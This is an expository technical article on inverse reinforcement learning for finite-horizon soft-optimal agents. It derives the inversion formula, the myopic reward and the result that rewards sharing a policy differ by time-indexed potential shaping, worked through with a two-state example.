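# Inferring rewards from time-dependent soft-optimal policies: finite horizons, terminal rewards and time-indexed potentials

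## Background: episodes, soft-optimal agents and the problem of inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost could be recovered from the optimal controls, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from observed choices. The problem rarely has a single answer, because many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. How many depends on the model of the agent. The agent considered here makes a fixed number of decisions and chooses partly at random, with better actions more probable than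 worse ones. Such an agent generally acts differently near the end of its run than at the start.

### Episodes, policies and discounting

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At time t, the agent is in state s, takes an action a, receives a running reward r_t(s,a), and moves to the next state s′ with probability P_t(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π_t(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state at each time. Policies, rewards and transitions are time-inhomogeneous if they change between time steps. A stationary reward is a running reward that is the same function of state and action at every time step.

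*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds on two versions of the model. In the infinite-horizon version, the process never stops, and a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k. This keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. In the finite-horizon version, the agent makes T decisions, at t = 0, ..., T−1, which make up an episode with horizon T. After the last decision, the agent reaches a state s_T and may receive a terminal reward g(s_T) for ending there. Since the total has only finitely many terms, γ may equal 1.

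### Soft-optimal agents

An agent that simply maximises expected reward never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. This makes the reward hard to infer, because an observer learns which action is best in each state but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then optimal. So does a reward of 1 for the action the agent took in each state and 0 for every other action.

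Entropy regularisation changes the objective in a way that makes the margins visible. The agent now maximises

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t ( r_t(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π_t(·|s_t)) ) + γ^T g(s_T) ],

where H(π_t(·|s)) = −Σ_a π_t(a|s) log π_t(a|s) is the entropy of the action choice. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ > 0 is the weight on entropy. The policy that maximises the whole expression is the soft-optimal policy, and the soft value V_t(s) is the best attainable reward plus weighted entropy from state s and time t onward.

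Every action then has positive probability. An action with probability p contributes −p log p to the entropy, and the slope of that curve, −log p − 1, grows without bound as p falls to zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto an action that had none therefore adds more through entropy than it loses in reward, provided the rewards are finite. At the optimum π_t(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ), where Q_t(s,a) is the value the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts soft-optimally afterwards. With λ = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. With λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely, so an agent at low temperature is hard to tell from a plain maximiser.

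A given reward has only one soft-optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) establishes this for finite horizons, with finite or continuous state and action sets, provided that the policy satisfies the optimality equations in every state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers the objective alone, which determines the policy only at accessible states, meaning states that some policy reaches with positive probability at the time in question. Behaviour in a state that the agent can never reach does not affect the objective.

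### The same model in economics

Economists derive this model without entropy and call it dynamic discrete choice. Each time their agent chooses, it draws a private taste shock for every action, adds the shock to the action's long-run value, and takes the action with the largest sum. Its choices look random to an outsider who cannot see the shocks. In Rust's well-known 1987 application, the choice was whether to replace a bus engine.

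If the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the two accounts coincide. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this for shocks of unit scale and mean zero and a temperature of 1. The probability that action a has the largest sum is exp(Q(s,a)) divided by the total of exp(Q(s,a′)) over all actions a′, which is the soft-optimal rule. The expected value of the largest sum is the logarithm of that total, which is the soft value. Kang works with an infinite horizon, but the argument treats each state separately, so it also applies at each step of an episode. A different temperature corresponds to shocks of a different scale. Fluctuating tastes and a liking for variety cannot be distinguished from any record of states and actions, and results in either field on what behaviour reveals about rewards also apply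 in the other.

### The inverse problem, and why the reward matters

Suppose an analyst knows the policy exactly for every state, action and time, as well as the transition probabilities, γ and λ, but doesn't know the reward. In practice, analysts have to estimate the policy from a limited number of episodes, but Cao and colleagues set that task aside. This is reasonable because any ambiguity that remains when the policy is known perfectly will also remain with any amount of data.

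The assumption that λ and γ are known is substantial. If the reward and the temperature both double, the policy does not change, so an analyst cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature using choices alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures all rewards in the resulting units. It also takes γ as given, since inferring it would require further assumptions or other sources of information.

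Someone who already has an agent's policy still needs the reward to predict how the agent will behave when conditions change. Imitation alone does not require it, because behavioural cloning copies an expert by fitting a policy to recorded decisions with supervised learning. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift whenever their circumstances do, so a rule fitted under the old circumstances predicts poorly under the new ones. Kang's examples include a marketing analyst who has records of coupon use and wants to predict the response to an offer that no customer has yet seen. Van der Laan and colleagues consider interventions that alter how states evolve or remove some of the available actions.

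Shehab and colleagues give a small example of why the inferred reward matters. An agent that moves from place A to place B may like B or dislike A. Both hypotheses fit the observed move equally well, and an imitator can ignore the difference. The difference matters once a third place, C, becomes available next to A. An agent that only wanted to leave A would be as happy with C as with B, while an agent that wanted B would prefer B.

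### Potential-based shaping

The main tool for describing such ambiguities came from work on the forward problem. Designers often add bonus rewards to help an algorithm learn, but these can lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 on reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 and a move back still loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 learning experiment, a simulated bicycle behaved in much the same way, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

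Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses are safe. Their answer starts from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and pays for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, the potential might rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. Moving forward then earns the bonus, moving back loses it, and a round trip gains nothing. More generally, the discounted sum of these bonuses along a path telescopes. Each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s′) of the next step, so a path of N moves leaves only −Φ(s_0) + γ^N Φ(s_N). The first term is the same whatever the agent does, and the second vanishes as N grows if γ is below 1. For the undiscounted case, Ng and colleagues assume a final absorbing state, which the agent is sure to enter and cannot leave, and the potential there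 has to be zero. A finite episode has the same problem at its last step, because γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where the agent ends up.

If the end of the episode is handled properly, shaping lowers the optimal value of every state s by Φ(s) and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the decision process, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Work on the inverse problem generally uses the opposite sign, φ = −Φ, and averages over the next state. The term added to the reward is then φ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) φ(s′), which raises the value of s by φ(s).

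### The infinite-horizon baseline

Ng and colleagues were after changes that are harmless in every environment. An analyst who watches one agent in one known environment has a different question, namely which rewards would have produced exactly this policy. Cao and colleagues answered it for soft-optimal agents with an infinite horizon. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, any γ below 1, and any function v of the state. Then there is exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the soft value:

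r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The policy does not constrain v. Every choice of v yields a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly, and no other rewards do, so the equivalence class (the set of all rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy in the given environment) has one free number per state. We can check this by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total, because the four action probabilities must add up to 1. This leaves 10 free numbers, one for each state.

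Any two rewards in the class differ by a shaping term φ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) φ(s′). If φ is the same number c in every state, this term is the constant (1−γ)c, which cannot be detected from observed choices. The reward can therefore be identified at best up to a constant, meaning one number added to the reward of every state and action.

The baseline result is undisputed. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the corresponding result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same class of rewards again. Randomness in the agent's choices helps because it shows how much better one action is than another in the same state. But this difference combines the immediate reward with the value of the states each action leads to, and the two can't be separated using the policy alone.

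### Why a finite horizon brings time into the policy

With an infinite horizon and unchanging rewards and transitions, the future from a given state looks the same at every time step, so the best action there does not depend on the time. With a finite horizon, it can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose that planting costs 1 and the harvest, two steps later, pays 3. Planting is worthwhile with three decisions left but not on the last decision, even though the cost and the price are the same. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, calls this a boundary effect and places the time-dependent phase of the optimal policy towards the end of the process, where little future reward remains.

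*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example where the best time-dependent policy earns significantly more than the best stationary one because it can leave a state at the right time.

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) points out that one can always remove the time-dependence by making time part of the state, so that "in R at time 0" and "in R at time 1" count as two states. This suggests an answer for the inverse problem: if the infinite-horizon ambiguity is one free number per state, the finite-horizon ambiguity should be one per state and time step, which is a time-indexed potential φ_t(s). But if the reward is stationary, the analyst sees how the agent acts under the same reward with different amounts of time left, which could be enough to separate immediate reward from later value.

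### A two-state example

The smallest case with all the relevant features has two states, L and R, and two deterministic actions, stay and switch. Stay keeps the agent where it is, and switch moves it to the other state. The horizon is T = 2, so the agent decides at t = 0 and again at t = 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the temperature is λ = 1.

The running reward is 1 for each decision made in R and 0 for each decision made in L, whichever action the agent takes. The terminal reward g is zero in both states. An agent that starts in L and switches immediately collects 0 for its first decision and 1 for its second. An agent that starts in R and stays there collects 2 in total. The reward depends on the state in which the agent decides, not the state it moves into, so arriving in R after the second decision earns nothing.

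## Computing a time-dependent policy from a reward, and inverting it

We solve the two-state example, or any other finite episode, by starting at the end. After the last decision only the terminal reward remains, so the last decision is an ordinary one-step choice. Solving it gives the value of each state at time T−1, which makes the decision at T−2 a one-step choice too, and so on back to t = 0.

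### The backward recursion

Cao and colleagues write this procedure out for a general terminal reward. It begins with

V_T(s) = g(s)

and repeats three steps for t = T−1, T−2, ..., 0:

Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + γ (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a),

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ),

and then, with both of these known, the policy

π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ).

Here (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a) is short for Σ_{s′} P_t(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′), the expected value of the next state. The first step adds the reward for an action to the discounted expected value of the next state. The other two steps solve the agent's decision problem in a single state.

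To see that they do, suppose the agent in state s takes each action with some probability p(a). Its expected reward plus weighted entropy is then Σ_a p(a) Q_t(s,a) − λ Σ_a p(a) log p(a). The third step is equivalent to Q_t = V_t + λ log π_t, and substituting this gives

V_t(s) − λ Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / π_t(a|s) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and π_t, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. So the agent's unique best choice is p = π_t, and the maximum it can attain is V_t(s).

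The log-sum-exp in the second step is a softened maximum. It is at least as large as the best Q_t(s,a), and with n actions it exceeds the best by at most λ log n, the bonus for choosing uniformly among n equally good actions. As λ falls to zero, the excess vanishes and the recursion becomes the standard one for an agent that maximises only reward.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same recursion from a different starting point. They describe each decision by numerical features, such as distance travelled or fuel used, and look for the most random policy whose expected feature totals match a demonstrator's. Solving this constrained problem requires one multiplier per feature, and these multipliers act as reward weights. The soft value appears as the constant that makes the action probabilities add up to 1. Their version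 has λ = 1 and no terminal reward.

Working backwards also saves a lot of computation. With 4 actions and 20 decisions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences. With 10 states, the recursion needs only 20 passes of about 400 multiplications each, because it handles each state once per time step, regardless of how the agent reached it.

### Solving the two-state example

The example has γ = λ = 1 and g = 0. At t = 1 no reward follows the decision, so Q_1 equals the running reward, which is 0 for both actions in L and 1 for both actions in R. Since the two actions in each state have equal Q-values, the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The soft values are V_1(L) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 and V_1(R) = 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.693. The log 2 in both is the entropy of this even choice.

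At t = 0 the destination matters, since R is worth exactly 1 more than L at the next step:

- In L, staying is worth 0 + 0.693 = 0.693 and switching is worth 0 + 1.693 = 1.693.
- In R, staying is worth 1 + 1.693 = 2.693 and switching is worth 1 + 0.693 = 1.693.

In both states, the action that leads to R is worth 1 more than the other action. The agent therefore takes it with probability e/(1+e), or about 0.731. The soft values are V_0(L) = log(e^0.693 + e^1.693) ≈ 2.006 and V_0(R) ≈ 3.006.

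We can check the first of these by adding the agent's expected rewards and the entropies of its choices. Starting from L, the agent receives no reward for its first decision and an expected reward of 0.731 for its second. The entropies of the two choices are 0.582 and 0.693, so the total is 2.006.

The reward never changes, yet the agent favours R at its first decision and is indifferent at its second. An observer who saw only the last decisions would see no preference for R.

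### From the policy back to the reward

Now suppose the analyst has the policy and wants the reward. Taking logarithms in the third step of the recursion and substituting the first gives

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) − γ (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a).

The true reward satisfies this equation with its own soft values, but the analyst doesn't know those values. What happens if the analyst makes them up? Cao and colleagues show that any guess works, as long as it agrees with the terminal reward at time T. Precisely: let π be any policy that gives every action positive probability at every time, choose any functions v_0, ..., v_{T−1} of the state, and set v_T = g. Then under the reward

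r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ (P_t v_{t+1})(s,a),

the soft-optimal policy is π and the soft values are v_0, ..., v_T.

The proof runs the recursion on this reward and checks that it returns v and π. At time T the soft value is g, which equals v_T by construction. Suppose the soft value at time t+1 is v_{t+1}. The first step then gives

Q_t = r_t + γP_t v_{t+1} = λ log π_t + v_t,

because the two terms containing v_{t+1} cancel. Putting this into the second step gives

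V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(v_t(s)/λ) = v_t(s) + λ log Σ_a π_t(a|s) = v_t(s),

since the action probabilities add up to 1 and log 1 = 0. The third step gives exp((Q_t − v_t)/λ) = π_t. So the claim holds at time t, and by induction at every earlier time.

No condition links v_t to v_{t+1}. The analyst may pick the value of each state at each time step separately, and the running reward absorbs whatever mismatch results. Once v is chosen, however, nothing else is free. Any reward with policy π and soft values v must satisfy the rearranged equation, so there is only one. Shehab and colleagues state the result in this form, with λ = 1 and a terminal value of zero. (Whether these rewards are all the rewards that fit the policy, and how many there are, is the subject of the next section.)

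### Why an infinite horizon needs a different proof

An infinite horizon has no last step at which to begin the induction. For a stationary policy and reward, the unknown function V appears on both sides of the equation V = λ log Σ_a exp((r + γPV)/λ), so V is a fixed point, a function that the right-hand side maps to itself. The guess v is one fixed point, but there could in principle be others.

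Cao and colleagues rule them out by looking at the discrepancy d(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the constructed reward into the fixed-point equation leaves

exp(d(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) d(s′) ).

An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so in the state where d is smallest, d is at least γ times a weighted average of d over the next states. That average is at least min d, so min d ≥ γ min d. In the state where d is largest, every term on the right is at most exp(γ max d), so max d ≤ γ max d. If γ is below 1, the first inequality rules out a negative minimum and the second rules out a positive maximum, so the discrepancy d is zero everywhere.

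If γ = 1, both inequalities hold trivially and the argument fails. The conclusion is also false, because any constant d solves the equation, so v and v plus a constant are both fixed points. In a finite episode, the terminal condition V_T = g determines the level of the values, and the induction does not depend on the size of γ. Shehab and colleagues therefore allow any γ from 0 to 1 inclusive, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use no discounting.

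The same difference affects how a policy is computed from a reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that repeatedly applying the infinite-horizon equation converges to the right values from any starting guess, because each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. Convergence is slow when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the error takes about 460 passes. The finite-horizon recursion gives the exact values after T passes.

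### The myopic reward

The simplest guess is v = 0 at every time. If the terminal reward is also zero, the formula reduces to

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the myopic reward. Its soft values are all zero, so Q_t equals r_t and optimizing each step separately gives the same policy as planning ahead. The reward is never positive, since logarithms of probabilities are not, but the entropy bonus exactly offsets it in expectation. If g is not zero, the reward for the last decision needs the extra term −γP_{T−1}g to cancel it.

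The table applies the formula to the two-state example. The third reward comes from a different guess, with v_1(R) = 1 and every other value zero.

| Time | State | Action | Probability | Original reward | Myopic reward | Reward with v_1(R) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L | stay | 0.269 | 0 | −1.313 | −1.313 |
| 0 | L | switch | 0.731 | 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 |
| 0 | R | stay | 0.731 | 1 | −0.313 | −1.313 |
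| 0 | R | switch | 0.269 | 1 | −1.313 | −1.313 |
| 1 | L | either | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1 | R | either | 0.5 | 1 | −0.693 | 0.307 |

All three rewards produce the same policy, but they explain differently why the agent heads for R. Under the original reward, the agent gets more reward for making decisions in R. Under the myopic reward, it gets more for moving to R (or staying there) at its first decision, and being in R afterwards brings no advantage. Under the third, every first action has the same negative reward, and the agent heads for R only because its second decision will be worth more there. The behaviour gives no evidence for one explanation over another. Guessing the true soft values, 2.006 and 3.006 at t = 0 and 0.693 and 1.693 at t = 1, would recover the original reward, but the policy does not identify them.

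Common methods assume the myopic reward or produce it. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which assumes a myopic demonstrator. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy together with a classifier that separates the policy's choices from the expert's. Gleave and Toyer show that if this training converges and the form of the reward function inside the classifier is unrestricted, that function equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. This is the stationary version of the myopic reward with λ = 1.

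A result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that such a reward adds little to plain imitation. They study a method that picks, from a set of candidate rewards, the one under which the expert's recorded behaviour is closest to optimal. If the candidates are the myopic rewards of some set of policies, this method is equivalent to maximum-likelihood behavioural cloning over the same policies. The equivalence holds for any finite number of recorded episodes.

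### A model that fits almost any behaviour

Since the construction works for every policy with positive probabilities, every such policy is soft-optimal for some time-dependent reward, even if the behaviour looks purposeless. Suppose an agent in the two-state example tosses a fair coin to choose its action at t = 0, then switches states with probability 0.99 at t = 1, whichever state it is in. This policy is soft-optimal for a reward of −0.693 for either action at t = 0, −0.010 for switching at t = 1 and −4.605 for staying at t = 1.

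So a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent plans ahead, or that it pursues anything beyond what its choice probabilities already describe. Rawat and Rust make the same point in the infinite-horizon setting about r = log π, which they call the trivial estimator. It fits observed behaviour perfectly and satisfies the optimality equation, but generally differs from the true reward.

This flexibility has limits. An agent that never takes some available action would need a reward of minus infinity for it, although no finite number of episodes can establish that a probability is exactly zero. An agent is also not soft-optimal if its choice depends on how it reached its current state, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on the state and the time. For example, the agent might behave differently in R at t = 1 depending on whether it started there. An analyst could detect this dependence,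 but could also restore the fit by adding the starting state to the state description. To make the model properly testable, the analyst has to restrict the reward. Cao and colleagues note, for instance, that an arbitrary policy need not be consistent with any stationary reward.

### Changing transitions and estimated policies

The formula still holds when the transitions change over time, and the proof is the same because the induction at time t involves only P_t. Cao and colleagues write the formula with a single transition law, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the law differ from step to step. When g = 0, the myopic reward does not depend on the transitions. For any other choice of v, the analyst must know P_t at each step where the expected value of v_{t+1} depends on the action or the state.

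Estimating the policy is harder with a finite horizon than with an infinite one. With an infinite horizon, an analyst can watch one agent for a long time and count how often it takes each action in each state, provided it keeps returning to every state. With a finite horizon, as Cao and colleagues observe, the analyst needs many episodes. Each episode contains only one decision at time t, made in one state. The natural estimate of π_t(a|s) is the fraction of episodes with the agent in state s at time t in which it then took action a.

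Pooling the time steps would give more data per state, but the resulting estimate would be wrong. If half the episodes of the two-state example start in L, the agent switches in about 65% of its decisions there, which matches neither the 73% at t = 0 nor the 50% at t = 1. Methods built for stationary policies, which Gleave and Toyer justify by treating the horizon as effectively infinite, would fit this kind of average.

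Errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* stresses for the discounted infinite-horizon case. Rare actions are the main problem because the reward is computed from the logarithm of each action's probability. With 500 observations of the first decision in L, the standard error of the estimated switching probability is about 0.02. This leads to an error of about 0.03 in the myopic reward for switching and 0.07 in the reward for staying, the less common action. At a temperature of 0.1, an action worth one unit less than the alternative is so rare that most datasets would contain no example of it, and the formula would give it a reward of minus infinity.

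## The rewards that share one policy: time-indexed potentials

The inversion formula produces every reward that fits the policy, because it returns any such reward when the analyst guesses that reward's soft values. We still need to find how two rewards in this equivalence class differ and what they have in common.

### The equivalence theorem

Take one environment, with transitions P_t, discount γ and temperature λ, and compare two rewards in it: a running reward r with terminal reward g, and a running reward r′ with terminal reward g′. Their soft-optimal policies agree in every state at every time if and only if there are functions φ_0, ..., φ_T of the state such that

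r′_t(s,a) − r_t(s,a) = φ_t(s) − γ (P_t φ_{t+1})(s,a) for t = 0, ..., T−1,

φ_T(s) = g′(s) − g(s).

Suppose first that both rewards produce the policy π, with soft values V and V′. The inversion formula holds for each of them:

r_t = λ log π_t + V_t − γP_t V_{t+1},

r′_t = λ log π_t + V′_t − γP_t V′_{t+1}.

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the policy and leaves the required form, with φ_t = V′_t − V_t. At time T the soft values are the terminal rewards, so φ_T = g′ − g.

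For the other direction, suppose that the rewards differ in this way. We show by backward induction that V′_t = V_t + φ_t. This holds at time T. If it holds at t+1, then

Q′_t = r′_t + γP_t V′_{t+1} = (r_t + φ_t − γP_t φ_{t+1}) + γP_t V_{t+1} + γP_t φ_{t+1} = Q_t + φ_t.

The Q-value of every action in state s at time t rises by the same amount, φ_t(s). The log-sum-exp rises by that amount too, so V′_t = V_t + φ_t. The shift then cancels in π′_t = exp((Q′_t − V′_t)/λ), which equals π_t.

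The potential is thus the change in soft value, and only one potential relates two rewards that share a policy. This lets us check whether two rewards share a policy without solving for either policy. We start from φ_T = g′ − g and work backwards, computing r′_t − r_t + γP_t φ_{t+1} for each state and action. If the result is the same for all actions in every state, it is φ_t, and we repeat the calculation at t−1. If two actions in some state give different results, the two policies differ in that state at time t.

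The condition does not depend on the temperature, so two rewards that share a soft-optimal policy at one temperature share one at every temperature. Observing the same agent at a second temperature would therefore not narrow the class. For an agent that simply maximises reward, only one direction of the theorem holds. Shaping still preserves the agent's optimal policies, but so do many other changes, such as adding a bonus for an action that was already the best.

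Adding c to φ_t(s) for a single state s and time t raises the reward of every action in s at time t by c. It also lowers the reward of each action at time t−1 by γc times the probability that the action leads to s. This earlier reduction offsets the expected discounted bonus for being in s. In the two-state example, this change turns the myopic reward into the reward with v_1(R) = 1. The rewards of both actions in R rise by 1 at t = 1, and the rewards of the two first actions that lead to R, switching from L and staying in R, fall by 1.

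Every difference between two members of the class is a sum of such transfers. At t = 0 there is no earlier decision whose reward could offset the change, so changing φ_0(s) only changes the reward for starting in s, and the agent does not choose where it starts. Changing φ_T alters the terminal reward, so the reward for the last decision must offset the change to keep the policy the same. If ending in R gave a reward of 1 in the two-state example, the agent would no longer be indifferent at t = 1 unless the reward for moving to R or staying there fell by 1. Knowing the terminal reward rules out transfers of this last kind, because φ_T is then zero.

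### Changes that give no action an advantage

The proof sums over states and actions but doesn't require finitely many of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theorem to general state and action spaces, which include continuous quantities such as a robot's position and the force it applies. Action probabilities become densities, sums become integrals, and the rewards and potentials must be bounded. Their version has no discounting and a terminal reward of zero.

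They also characterise the harmless changes using the advantage of an action. This is the expected total reward from taking the action now and following a given policy afterwards, minus the expected total from following the policy straight away. Neither total includes an entropy term. The rewards r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when, with the change h = r′ − r as the only reward, no action has an advantage over any other in any state, at any time, under any policy.

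To see why, take h_t = φ_t − P_t φ_{t+1} with φ_T = 0. At the last decision, the agent receives φ_{T−1}(s) whatever it does. At the decision before that, it receives φ_{T−2}(s) minus the expected value of φ_{T−1} at the next state, and the last decision adds that amount back on average. By backward induction, every policy collects an expected total of φ_t(s) from state s and time t onward, so h gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

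Conversely, let V_t(s) now be the expected total of h under some policy. If every action has zero advantage under that policy, then every action is worth V_t(s), so h_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a), which is a shaping term with potential V. This argument uses only one policy, so checking that all advantages are zero under a single policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random, is enough to show that they are zero under every policy.

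The results so far assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider an observer who knows only the distribution of trajectories. In that case, the reward can change in any way at states and actions that the agent reaches with probability zero, without affecting that distribution.

### Time-dependent potentials in reward design

Potentials that vary with time entered reinforcement learning as a tool for designers. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, were concerned with methods that compute a potential automatically and keep revising it while the agent learns. The existing proofs assumed a fixed potential, and some researchers believed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise for bonuses of the form

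F(s,t,s′,t′) = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The agent thus leaves each state with the same potential with which it entered, and the terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential. The total reward of any sequence of states and actions changes by −Φ(s_0,t_0), whatever happens to the potential later. To illustrate this, they trained agents with random potentials that never stabilised.

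Their proof requires the learner to choose between actions by the differences between the actions' values, which soft-max choice does. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ(s), but no starting values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because they are set before its later revisions are known.

Devlin and Kudenko wrote the sum for a process that never ends and left the boundary condition implicit. In an August 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) restates the theorem with explicit conditions. Either the process continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are uniformly bounded, or the episode is finite and the potential at its end, usually set to zero, does not depend on the agent's last action. Bahrpeyma also warns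 that if a learner reuses stored transitions and updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old one for the departure state, consecutive terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still relies on this result to justify improving a potential throughout training, again with a potential of zero in terminal states. The equivalence theorem gives the same boundary condition when the designer may not change the terminal reward, because then g′ = g.

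A designer only needs to know that shaping is harmless, but an analyst also needs to know that no other change to the reward is. Ng and colleagues proved that no other bonus is safe in general for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthen this result for fixed potentials and an infinite horizon. They show that even a designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, has no other safe additive bonus, provided that the agent might be able to choose between the possible next states. Both results depend on uncertainty about the environment. In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the environment completely, and shaping is the only harmless change because soft-optimal choice probabilities respond to every difference in value between two actions, however small.

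### Time as part of the state

If time is part of the state, a time-indexed potential φ_t(s) is an ordinary potential on the pairs (s,t), and the shaping term φ_t(s) − γ(P_t φ_{t+1})(s,a) is the usual one for this larger process. The two-state example then has six states, the pairs from (L,0) to (R,2), and the agent never visits any of them twice. This confirms the guess from the infinite-horizon baseline that the finite-horizon ambiguity is one free number per state and time step, apart from the condition at T.

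Bahrpeyma also reads Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as a statement about a process whose state includes time, but points out that adding time is not always enough. If a designer computes the potential from the learner's current value estimates, the state must include those estimates too. The guarantee then applies to the learner and its environment together, and does not automatically carry over to the original problem. In the inverse problem, φ_t depends only on the state and the time, so adding time to the state is enough.

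The enlargement discards the connection between a state's rewards at different times, because "R at time 0" and "R at time 1" become separate states. Of the three rewards listed earlier for the two-state example, only the original one is stationary. The potential that turns it into the myopic reward changes the reward for staying in R by −1.313 at t = 0 and by −1.693 at t = 1. A general theorem about ordinary potentials cannot exclude such time-dependent changes, so an analyst who believes the reward is stationary has to impose stationarity as a further condition.

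### Total reward along a trajectory

The rewards in one class distribute reward differently over the steps of an episode. Their totals are much closer together. Suppose for now that transitions are deterministic, so that (P_t φ_{t+1})(s_t,a_t) is just φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). With T = 2, the discounted changes along a trajectory, including the change in terminal reward, add up to

[φ_0(s_0) − γφ_1(s_1)] + γ[φ_1(s_1) − γφ_2(s_2)] + γ²φ_2(s_2) = φ_0(s_0).

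The same cancellation happens for any horizon, so the total reward of a trajectory changes by φ_0(s_0), which depends only on where the trajectory starts.

Jenner and colleagues compare this with conservative force fields in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route. With discounting, the routes must also have the same number of steps, as they always do in an episode of fixed length. They also rederive time-dependent potentials by treating shaping as the counterpart of a gauge transformation in physics, which changes the mathematical description of a system but not its motion.

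Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards trajectory equivalent if their totals differ by the same constant on all possible trajectories from the same starting state. Their first theorem states that, with deterministic transitions and a single starting state, the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent identifies the reward up to this equivalence. We can derive it from the inversion formula, which for deterministic transitions reads

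λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r_t(s_t,a_t) + γV_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t).

Multiply by γ^t and add up over t. The soft values cancel in pairs, except for V_0(s_0) at the start and γ^T g(s_T) at the end, which leaves

Σ_t γ^t r_t(s_t,a_t) + γ^T g(s_T) = V_0(s_0) + λ Σ_t γ^t log π_t(a_t|s_t).

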